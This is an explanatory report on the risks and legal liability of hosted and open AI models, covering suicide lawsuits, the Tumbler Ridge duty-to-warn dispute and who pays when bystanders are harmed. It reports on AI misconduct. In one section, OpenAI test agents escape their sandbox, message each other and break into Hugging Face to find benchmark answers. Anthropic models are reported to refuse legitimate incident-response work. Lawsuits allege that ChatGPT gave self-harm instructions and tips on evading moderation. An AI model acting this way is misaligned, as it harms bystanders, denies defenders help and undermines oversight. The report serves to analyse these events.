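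Anthropic had disclosed the hidden limits in the model's system card, but a person who received a poor answer could not tell whether the limits had caused it. The company estimated that they would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, and after criticism it decided to make them visible. A provider could use the same method on any subject, and its customers would have to trust it to tell them which subjects were affected.

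### Conversations on the provider's servers

Everything a person types into a hosted model goes to the company that runs it. Rescorla (2026) points out in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that users therefore have to trust the provider both to give appropriate answers and not to misuse their data. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and family quarrels, so a provider that breaks this trust could do them serious harm.

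Some of the data storage is for safety. Anthropic requires Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. It says it needs the data to study and stop jailbreaks that get past its other safeguards, and concedes that the policy has real downsides with customers.

Most of the people whose data Anthropic keeps have never tried a jailbreak. They may benefit a little from a better-guarded model, but they also bear risks that immediate deletion of their conversations would avoid. A thief could steal the records, a court could demand them, or a reviewer could read them after a false alarm.

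Children's data has already led to lawsuits. The eight states accuse OpenAI of collecting it without proper consent and without taking appropriate steps to find out which users are children. The day before the states sued, a mother filed a proposed class action on behalf of her two children over the company's acquisition of children's data. A provider can protect children better if it knows which users they are, but checking ages usually means collecting more information about adults too.

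### When a model disappears

In June 2026, Anthropic's customers suddenly lost access to Fable 5. The US government's order applied only to foreign nationals, but the security company Snyk explains that Anthropic could comply at short notice only by shutting everyone out, including American customers.

Anthropic said the jailbreak that prompted the order was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. It added that other models could do the same and that defenders relied on this ability every day. The government did not publish its directive, so the public account of the dispute comes largely from Anthropic.

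Teams that used Fable 5 to find weaknesses in their own software lost protection when it was shut down. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the decision. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised the letter and warned that the government had set a precedent against using American models for defensive research.

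A team with a downloaded model could have kept working, but its model would probably have been less capable on ordinary days. The safer choice may therefore be to use the closed model and keep an open one as a backup.

### Deaths after long conversations

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. He died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that the chatbot encouraged their son to harm himself and gave him instructions.

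The parents make seven claims in their *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025). Two are for strict product liability, which does not require them to prove that OpenAI was careless. They argue that ChatGPT's design was defective and that the company failed to warn people of its dangers. Two more are for negligence on the same grounds, and another is based on California's unfair competition law. The other two are a wrongful death claim, for the family's own loss, and a survival action, which continues claims their son could have made if he had lived.

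The parents' case depends partly on what OpenAI could have done with its control over ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes their argument that the company already had technology for blocking requests and used it to protect copyrighted material, but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If the model had been running on a home computer, no company could have intervened.

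On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published a post saying it hoped to improve its safeguards by refining how it blocked content and making it easier for users to reach emergency services. The company has since disputed the family's allegations in court, according to a law firm's summary, *Can a Company Be Liable for Wrongful Death*.

OpenAI has also argued in the wider litigation that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If the courts agree, strict product liability will not apply, and the families will have to rely on claims such as negligence. The families reply that the company made design choices, such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety, that amount to product defects.

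Other families have brought similar cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five early suits over deaths, in which the users were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48 years old. Better age checks could not have protected the three adults. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes the case of the 23-year-old, Zane Shamblin. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o, so they blame a change that OpenAI made for all its users.

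Some of the alleged failures are more recent. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, almost eight months after OpenAI's post about better safeguards. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that his father alleges ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services after the boy expressed suicidal thoughts. If that is right, the improvements did not work in the kind of case they were meant for.

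Bad advice can also kill someone who does not want to die. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to reduce the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. A safeguard meant to detect signs of suicidal thinking would probably miss such a conversation.

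In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve product liability lawsuits against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By July there were about two dozen, and Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that lawyers expected at least 50 and that the litigation could last for years. On 1 December the coordinated group had 33 cases, and whether a chatbot is a product or a service was still a central question.

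The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, is also suing OpenAI in federal court over his suicide. Daily Journal (2026) reports that in April the judge refused to pause the case while a state court heard the case over his mother's death. Florida sued OpenAI in June. With the eight October suits, nine states now accuse the company of harming users.

The number of lawsuits does not measure how dangerous closed chatbots are. The families' allegations are not findings, and some of the people who died might have died even if they had never used a chatbot. Nobody can tell from the suits how many people a crisis message helped. The lack of a similar wave of cases about local models does not show that those models are safer, since a family might never find the conversations and would have no provider to sue.

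Providers can also protect people by locking an account, sometimes under a court order. In April 2026, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The man's former girlfriend had sued, alleging that ChatGPT fuelled his delusions about her. The lock was mainly meant to protect her, but if she was right about the delusions, it may have helped him too. He could still have turned to another chatbot.

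### Running a model at home

A person who runs an open-weight model on their own computer avoids many of these problems. No company stores their conversations, the model stays the same until they change it, and no government order can switch it off.

But nobody is monitoring the conversation if a home user gets into trouble. The model's training may lead it to respond carefully to someone in distress, but there is usually no separate filter to detect signs of a crisis.

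Home users may also have to accept a weaker model, since the most capable ones need specialised hardware. Their medical questions would stay private, but the answers might be worse. Someone who uses an open-weight model through a hosting company doesn't have to buy the hardware, but has to trust that company with the conversation.

Downloading a model can also expose users to malware. In 2026, criminals put a fake version of an OpenAI privacy filter on Hugging Face. For about 18 hours, anyone who loaded it also ran a program that stole browser sessions and the recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets. The security company HiddenLayer found six related uploads, all from one account, that imitated other popular models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

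Hugging Face disabled the files soon after the discovery became public. People who downloaded them therefore depended on a central company to remove a fraud, much as users of a closed model do. Hugging Face could not recover what the program had already taken.

Customers of closed models also encounter fraud, such as the resellers who stole Claude users' login details. They can avoid most of it by using the provider's official app, and the provider can cancel a stolen login or access key once it notices the theft. Someone looking for an open model has to choose among many uploads, often from strangers. Even a model that contains no malware may behave maliciously if an untrustworthy developer trained it, so Rescorla wants trusted developers to offer both hosted and open-weight models.

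### The Hugging Face breach

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The company used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The models worked as agents, using tools and pursuing a goal without a person directing each step. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that protect its public products so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. A research model that the company never intended to release carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that month, was also somewhat involved.

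Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that 198 of them had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves. The agents looked for the answers elsewhere. They escaped the sandbox by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software that the test environment relied on. They then guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and broke in.

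Hugging Face had no part in the test. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on its production systems, obtained internal credentials and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that they tampered with the public models or datasets on the site. OpenAI (2026) reports that the agents also used accounts on four other services and that it had begun to notify the services' owners.

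OpenAI had several chances to prevent the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission and left messages for one another in a shared service | An internal team noticed, but leaders responsible for security incidents still did not grasp the importance of the messages in early July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected suspicious activity on the research network, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
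| 5 July | Staff found that someone had gained administrator control of an internal service | They took the service offline and added protections, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | OpenAI did not stop them |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unknown AI agent | The next day, OpenAI asked whether the attack had affected its own data |
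| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack | It told Hugging Face and stopped the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly named its models as the attackers | |

OpenAI ran the models itself, but it discovered that its agents were responsible only about a week after the break-in ended, when the victim had already announced the attack. The company had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal programming work and paid less attention to research tests.

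OpenAI's customers were better protected than Hugging Face. In later experiments, OpenAI found that models were more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when run with the instructions and software used in its public products. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These are OpenAI's own early results. If they hold up, the safeguards made the public version much safer, but they could not protect a bystander attacked by a version without them.

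Hugging Face's own AI tools first alerted it to the attack. Its staff then had to reconstruct the attacker's actions from more than 17,000 recorded events. They began with hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained large amounts of real attack code. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

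The team switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. The analysis took hours, when it would usually have taken days. Because the model ran locally, the attack data and the stolen credentials in it never left the company.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, thought the breach vindicated open models. His *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) argues that a closed model caused the attack, other closed models failed to help because of their guardrails, and an open model did help. Ng accepted that models should refuse some requests, such as those for clearly criminal acts, but concluded that open models make cyber defence easier and so increase safety.

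The second half of that argument is stronger than the first. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face because OpenAI had turned off their safeguards and failed to contain them. A developer testing an open-weight model before release could make the same mistakes. The attack shows that keeping a model's weights private is not enough to protect bystanders, but not that they would have been safer if OpenAI had published the weights.

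The refusals are better evidence for Ng's view, because the open model did a job the closed ones would not. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the programmer Willison (2026) likewise argued that restrictions meant to make people safer might be having the opposite effect. Willison found it infuriating that OpenAI's models could attack Hugging Face but not help defend it. Hugging Face later named only Anthropic's models, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's would have refused.

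GLM-5.2 never refused CAISI's exploit tasks either, so an attacker could have got help from it as easily as Hugging Face did.

Refusals are especially harmful during an attack. The security group Cisco Talos says each one sends an analyst back to working by hand, when there may be no time to spare. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that a provider might also flag the defender's account. That could happen because a victim who submits thousands of real attack commands looks much like an attacker. Both companies have an interest in the argument, since Cisco sells security products and Hugging Face's business is built around open models.

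Hugging Face drew a more limited conclusion than Ng. It wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it passed its complaint to the providers. It advised having a capable model tested and ready on one's own machines before an attack. That is easier for Hugging Face, which has skilled staff and powerful hardware, than for a small business.

After the breach, OpenAI stopped all work with the research model on 25 July and restricted access to its weights. It also tightened the limits on what agents can reach during tests and extended its monitoring of their reasoning, aiming to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning sign. OpenAI says that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

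A faster alert might not have been enough, since staff received one on 27 June and let the test continue. OpenAI's new rule may matter more. The company now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Iowa has made OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents a separate claim in its lawsuit.

To address the refusals, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its verified-access programme for defenders. But the agents were inside Hugging Face for about two days, and even Anthropic's target for handling such applications is two days, so a victim who applied only after noticing an attack might not get access until it was over.

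## Must a company warn others when a user's chats show a threat?

No court has yet held that an AI company must warn anyone about a user who seems dangerous. American law sometimes requires psychotherapists to give such warnings. In 2026, survivors of a school shooting, victims' families and the government of British Columbia sued OpenAI for not telling the police about the killer's chats. In *B.C. sues OpenAI*, Sharma (2026) noted that every claim in the province's suit was untested.

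### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account for rule violations and banned it. They also considered telling the police, but did not. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed all this in a letter to Canada's AI minister, and wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

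It is less certain what OpenAI's staff wanted to do. Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police* cites a Wall Street Journal report in which company sources said that about a dozen employees had debated calling the police. The chats had described gun violence over several days. OpenAI has confirmed that it considered alerting the Canadian authorities. British Columbia's complaint goes further. According to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, it alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police. If that is true, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

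On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then went to a secondary school, where she killed five children and a teacher before killing herself. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that 27 people were injured.

After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had got around the ban by using a second ChatGPT account, which its system for spotting banned users had missed. Police confirmed that the company contacted them about her only after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

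In April, Sam Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). The apology does not settle whether the law required OpenAI to alert the police, since a company can regret a legal choice.

By September, the victims and their families had brought 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). Eby blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation. On 21 September, British Columbia and the local school board filed their own suit, making eight claims under California law. OpenAI had already asked the California court to dismiss the families' cases, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler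 Ridge shooting*). Where the cases are heard could affect the outcome because the leading decision on the duty to warn comes from California and does not bind Canadian courts.

On 3 December, the federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, refused to seal the chats quoted in the lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) lists OpenAI's three reasons for sealing them: a continuing police investigation, an American law on stored electronic messages, and British Columbia's privacy law. Corley found none of them sufficient. Neither the police nor any provincial body had asked for secrecy, and the province wanted the material public. She allowed the parties to black out references to third parties and guidance on making weapons. The decision on the complete logs was still to come. Her ruling did not decide whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

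Four days later, the full text of OpenAI's latest motion to dismiss became public. In it, OpenAI denies that it has the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person. By the company's count, ChatGPT turned down Van Rootselaar's requests over 1,800 times and suggested on more than 500 occasions that she get professional help. OpenAI also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively.

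The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT wrote violent stories for her, according to Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter*. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT also advised her on getting around OpenAI's moderation. Both sides' accounts of the chats could be accurate, because a model can refuse hundreds of requests and still answer others. But the refusals do not rebut the complaint that OpenAI knew about a threat and kept quiet. They may even help the plaintiffs, since each was a sign of danger that the company could have investigated.

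### What the law requires of therapists

In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could readily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly, decided he was rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

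Her parents sued, and the California Supreme Court decided *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* in 1976. People ordinarily have no legal duty to control someone else's behaviour or to warn those it may endanger. The court applied an exception for anyone with a special relationship to the dangerous person or the potential victim, and held that a therapist has such a relationship with a patient. A therapist who concludes that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, or should conclude so by the standards of the profession, must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the facts, this could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

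The campus police also knew about the threat, but they had no special relationship with Tarasoff or Poddar, so the court did not hold them responsible for failing to warn her. That part of the decision helps OpenAI, because it means that knowing about a danger does not by itself create a duty to warn.

Four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*, the same court considered the case of a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood if released. The county released him, and within a day he killed a boy who lived nearby. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the police or local parents, because the threat did not identify any particular child. In 1985, California's legislature also limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

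Other states disagree about how far the duty should go. The Supreme Court of Texas declined to adopt it in 1999. Washington's highest court held in 2016 that a mental health professional could owe a duty to foreseeable victims whom the patient had never threatened.

The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases therefore face two obstacles under California law. They have to show that OpenAI had a special relationship with a user it had never met. They may also have to show that the chats pointed to identifiable victims, which will be difficult unless Van Rootselaar named a person or the school. They can reply that *Thompson* was partly about the futility of warning a whole neighbourhood, whereas OpenAI could have told the police about one particular user.

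OpenAI is making a similar defence over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues it had no duty to warn and could not have known what the gunman planned. The second argument is harder to make about the Tumbler Ridge attack, because OpenAI staff had discussed the user months earlier.

### Should the duty cover chatbots?

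People confide in chatbots as they might in a therapist, and a provider may be the only outsider who learns of a plan. In Tumbler Ridge, staff had already reviewed the account, so a duty to report what they knew would have required no new surveillance. A phone call is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent. Banning a user may protect the company's service but leave that person just as dangerous to everyone else.

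American law already requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they find it, though not to look for it. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for threats of violence, but it would be harder to apply. An illegal image is itself evidence of a crime, whereas reviewers would have to work out whether a violent chat is a plan, a fantasy or a draft of a novel.

A therapist is better placed to make that judgement than an AI company's reviewers, who usually have little information beyond the text of the chats. Therapists meet their patients, know some of their history and are trained to assess risk. They can sometimes arrange a hospital admission.

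A duty to report known threats could also discourage companies from finding out about them. If human review creates legal risk, a company can save money and reduce its liability by reviewing less. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring reasonable monitoring, but then the government would be ordering companies to search everyone's conversations.

Reporting may also stop users from talking to a chatbot, which then cannot urge them to get help. Justice Clark argued in his *Tarasoff* dissent that patients who could not rely on confidentiality would avoid treatment, and that more violence could follow. The economist Griffin Edwards later compared American states in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn had increased homicides by 5 percent. One study cannot rule out that other differences between the states explain the increase, and ChatGPT is not a treatment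 for violent impulses, but the result is a reason not to assume that a duty to warn saves lives.

### How many false alarms?

Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and 5,000 of them are planning serious harm. An automated detector that flags 90 percent of the planners and 0.1 percent of everyone else would flag 4,500 planners and about 500,000 harmless users. Fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct, because harmless users outnumber planners by about 100,000 to one.

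If the company reported every flag, the police would receive about half a million names, nearly all of them useless. The company could have staff read the flagged conversations first. If the flags arrived over a year and each took 15 minutes to check, this would take about 70 full-time reviewers, which a large AI company could easily afford.

The reviewers would make mistakes too, and the company would have to decide which mistakes to risk. Suppose a lenient review forwards 80 percent of the flagged planners and 2 percent of the false alarms, while a strict review, which demands clearer evidence, forwards 50 percent of those planners and 0.1 percent of the false alarms.

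| What the company reports | Planners reported | Planners missed | Harmless people reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag | 4,500 | 500 | 500,000 | 0.9 percent |
| Flags that pass a lenient review | 3,600 | 1,400 | 10,000 | 26 percent |
| Flags that pass a strict review | 2,250 | 2,750 | 500 | 82 percent |

Moving from the lenient review to the strict one spares 9,500 harmless people a visit from the police but misses another 1,350 planners, which is about seven people spared for each extra planner missed. If only one planner in ten would attack anyone, and the police could stop half of those attacks, the lenient review would lead to about 140 unnecessary visits for each attack it prevented. Many readers would accept seven unnecessary visits to stop one killer, but they might not accept 140.

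A strict threshold will miss some killers even when reviewers apply it correctly, so the shooting alone does not show that OpenAI's threshold was too high or that its staff misapplied it. This is partly why the alleged recommendation matters. If the reviewers thought the case met the threshold and managers overruled them, the failure was not just an unavoidable result of a strict threshold.

The figures in this example are invented. OpenAI could replace them with real ones, since it knows how many accounts its systems flag and how many it reports. Its published counts instead cover requests for user data from governments and police forces. It received 309 in the second half of 2025, ten of them emergency requests. These counts do not show how often OpenAI itself contacted the authorities.

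### How OpenAI's threshold changed

When OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account, its policy was to tell the police only about "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Edelson, a law firm that was pressing OpenAI to disclose what it knew, quotes that wording in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. The firm also relays one of OpenAI's reasons for caution, which is that officers who turn up unannounced could distress a young person.

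O'Leary's letter of 26 February 2026 described a looser test, under which OpenAI no longer expected a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack before considering a referral. The company had consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and policing in the preceding months. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it discovered the account now.

That sentence is the clearest evidence that the threshold moved, because the official wording hardly changed. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, still promised to notify the police of an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Staff could apply those words narrowly or broadly, so outsiders cannot tell from the policy how many more people OpenAI now reports.

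OpenAI's looser test goes further than California requires of therapists, since it does not depend on an identifiable victim. But the test is voluntary, so the company can tighten it again at any time. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI failed to deliver promised reforms, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

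A company can also warn people other than the police. OpenAI may notify parents when a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress, and in April it announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes an earlier statement that the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, a policy that was more protective of privacy. A relative may respond more gently than an armed officer, but could also be the intended victim. Van Rootselaar's first two victims were her mother and stepbrother.

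### What lawmakers have proposed

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. If a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, a chatbot service would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service with a human available right then. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) says this is almost certainly a response to Tumbler Ridge. A service that broke the law could face a penalty of up to $10 million or 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

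The bill would not require the service to call the police. DLA Piper explains that it relies instead on transparency, requiring companies to publish their safety policies and internal statistics. To Do Canada's *What Bill C-34 could mean for children under 16 on social media* adds that chatbot services would have to be open about their thresholds for reporting a crisis. This would let outsiders compare companies' rules and might reveal whether a company had made a change it promised. But a company could comply with the bill and still keep a reporting threshold that Van Rootselaar's chats would not have met.

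The requirement to redirect users might not have stopped her either. If OpenAI's count is right, ChatGPT had already recommended professional help more than 500 times. An interruption and a live person would be harder to ignore than a suggestion in a chat, but the user could still close the window.

British Columbia welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The bill had only reached second reading by August, and DLA Piper expected its detailed rules to take years.

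California has taken a similar approach to companion chatbots, which are designed to meet users' social needs. Its law SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of these chatbots to have a procedure for referring users to crisis services if they express suicidal thoughts. The law does not require operators to report threats against other people.

The European Union comes closer to a duty to warn. Article 18 of its Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The duty covers likely future crimes as well as past ones, and it does not depend on a special relationship or a named victim. The law defines hosting as storing information that users provide, and it is not settled how far private chatbot conversations fit that definition. If they do, chatbot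 providers have a broader duty under the European rule than therapists have under *Tarasoff*.

### Privacy objections

People who oppose police referrals worry about innocent users as well as surveillance. Futurism asked how OpenAI would protect people from swatting, in which a hoaxer gets armed police sent to someone else's home. A hoaxer could open an account in another person's name and type threats into it. Stricter identity checks would make this harder but would further reduce users' privacy.

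Futurism also asked how OpenAI would know where a user was. A wrong address could send police to a stranger. Even at the right address, armed officers with little mental health training might make a crisis worse. Trained crisis workers could go instead, but only where such a service exists and the company knows how to reach it.

A legal duty would raise a further objection that a voluntary policy does not. When a government orders a company to look through private messages and hand over suspicious ones, the company is in effect searching on the government's behalf. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's possible effects on constitutional rights, lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the rights involved, even though the bill does not require reports to the police. A narrower rule covering only threats that human reviewers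 had already found credible would intrude less on privacy but would miss any threats the company had not noticed.

### Models that nobody monitors

The publisher of an open-weight model could not comply with any of these duties for downloaded copies, because it does not see the chats. If Van Rootselaar had typed the same messages into a model running on her own computer, no system would have flagged them and no staff would have debated what to do. Lawmakers could still apply these duties to a company that hosts an open-weight model for customers, as they could to any other provider.

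If providers report more users, some people planning violence may switch to models they run on their own computers. According to OpenAI, Van Rootselaar complained about a ChatGPT update in late 2025 and wrote that she would use another AI tool, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent. But OpenAI had already banned her in June, and she had gone back to ChatGPT after the ban.

In the earlier example, suppose the lenient review drove a fifth of the planners to models that nobody monitors, and the strict one drove away none. The company would still report 2,880 planners under the lenient review, compared with 2,250 under the strict one. It would report fewer under the lenient review only if that review drove away more than three in eight planners.

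## Who pays when a bystander is hurt?

A bystander hurt through someone else's use of an AI model usually bears the loss unless they can find the attacker and the attacker has money. They can also sue the company that ran the model, but in December 2026 American courts were still working out when such a company has to pay. If the company pays for little of the harm, it has less reason to prevent it.

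### A safeguard worth more than it costs

Suppose misuse of a company's model does $10,000 of harm to bystanders in an average year, and a safeguard costing $4,000 a year would halve that. The safeguard would prevent $5,000 of harm, so society would gain $1,000 a year. But a company that expects to pay for only 30 percent of the harm would save just $1,500, so it will not buy the safeguard if it considers only its own costs.

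A company could easily end up paying for about 30 percent of the harm. To be compensated, a victim has to find out which model the attacker used and then win in court or obtain a settlement. If 60 percent of victims did the first and half of those did the second, the company would pay for 30 percent of the harm. In this example, the safeguard would save the company money only if it expected to pay for at least 80 percent.

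Companies have other reasons to protect bystanders, such as the risk of bad publicity and pressure from regulators or their own staff. Customers are less likely to demand this protection. They may pay more for a service that guards their own data, but they gain little from a filter that protects a stranger.

Making the company pay for all the harm done through its own model can also lead to a poor result. Suppose attackers would switch to another model and still do half of the harm that the safeguard blocks. The safeguard would then prevent only $2,500 of harm, which is less than it costs. The company would still buy it, because doing so would save the company $5,000 in payments to victims. Some of those victims would still be hurt through the other model and could sue its developer instead.

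### What users agree to

In their terms of use, providers limit what they owe customers. The table compares OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users outside Europe, with Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Most the company agrees to pay a user | $100, or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months if that is more | $100, or what the user paid in the previous six months if that is more |
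| Limit for someone who has paid $20 a month for a year | $240 | $120 |
| Who must cover the company's costs if an outsider sues over their use | Businesses and organisations | Every user |

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer their services "as is" and place much of the responsibility on users. OpenAI's users must check the model's answers before relying on them, and may not use answers about a person to decide matters such as that person's job, housing or credit. Anthropic's users are responsible for any actions Claude takes on their behalf. OpenAI also sends most disputes to a private arbitrator and forbids class actions, though a new user can opt out of arbitration within 30 days.

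Both sets of terms acknowledge that courts will not always enforce these limits. In Britain, for example, a business can't use a contract to limit its liability to a consumer for death or injury caused by its negligence. OpenAI has separate terms for users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

A contract binds only the people who agree to it. Anthropic's limit covers its liability "to you", meaning the user, so a stranger harmed by the user can sue Anthropic for the whole loss. In principle, a bystander has stronger rights than a paying customer hurt in the same incident.

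The last row of the table describes an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses. If a bystander won $1 million from Anthropic because of something a user did, Anthropic could try to recover the money from that user. The bystander would still be entitled to the full award. Few criminals could repay that much, so the clause is probably a bigger threat to an honest user with savings, for instance if Claude damages a stranger's files while working for the user.

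Under its *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI also promises to cover customers of its programming interface if someone claims that the model's output infringes their intellectual property. There are exceptions, such as when the customer should have known about the infringement. Businesses want this protection because a copyright owner might sue them. People who might be stalked or defrauded have no contract with OpenAI through which to negotiate similar protection.

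Terms of use can still cause trouble for bystanders, because many will have an account with the company they want to sue. In January 2026, the writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York over sexualised images of her that other people had made with Grok. xAI then sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring her case there.

A provider's warnings to its users can also weaken a bystander's case. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024), OpenAI relied partly on the warning in its terms that ChatGPT makes things up. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because such warnings meant that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters had not agreed to the terms, but they were evidence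 of how a reader would understand ChatGPT. The same argument would not help OpenAI much in a poisoning case, because a warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes does not protect the intended victim.

### Bystanders who have sued

In November 2025, ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a website that tracks AI litigation, counted only six product liability suits and six defamation suits against AI companies in the United States. Since then, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs and several other people have sued OpenAI over violence or stalking by ChatGPT users.

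Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and her heirs sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the heirs allege that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. Courthouse News reports that her estate and his make the same legal claims, so OpenAI could have to compensate both. Both cases were continuing in April 2026.

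Vandana Joshi's husband, Tiru Chabba, was one of two people killed in the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Joshi sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. According to PBS, she alleges that the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, asked ChatGPT when the area near the student union was busiest. She argues that OpenAI should have given ChatGPT a way to alert someone that the police might need to investigate. Ikner has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit in September, and Joshi opposed the request in October.

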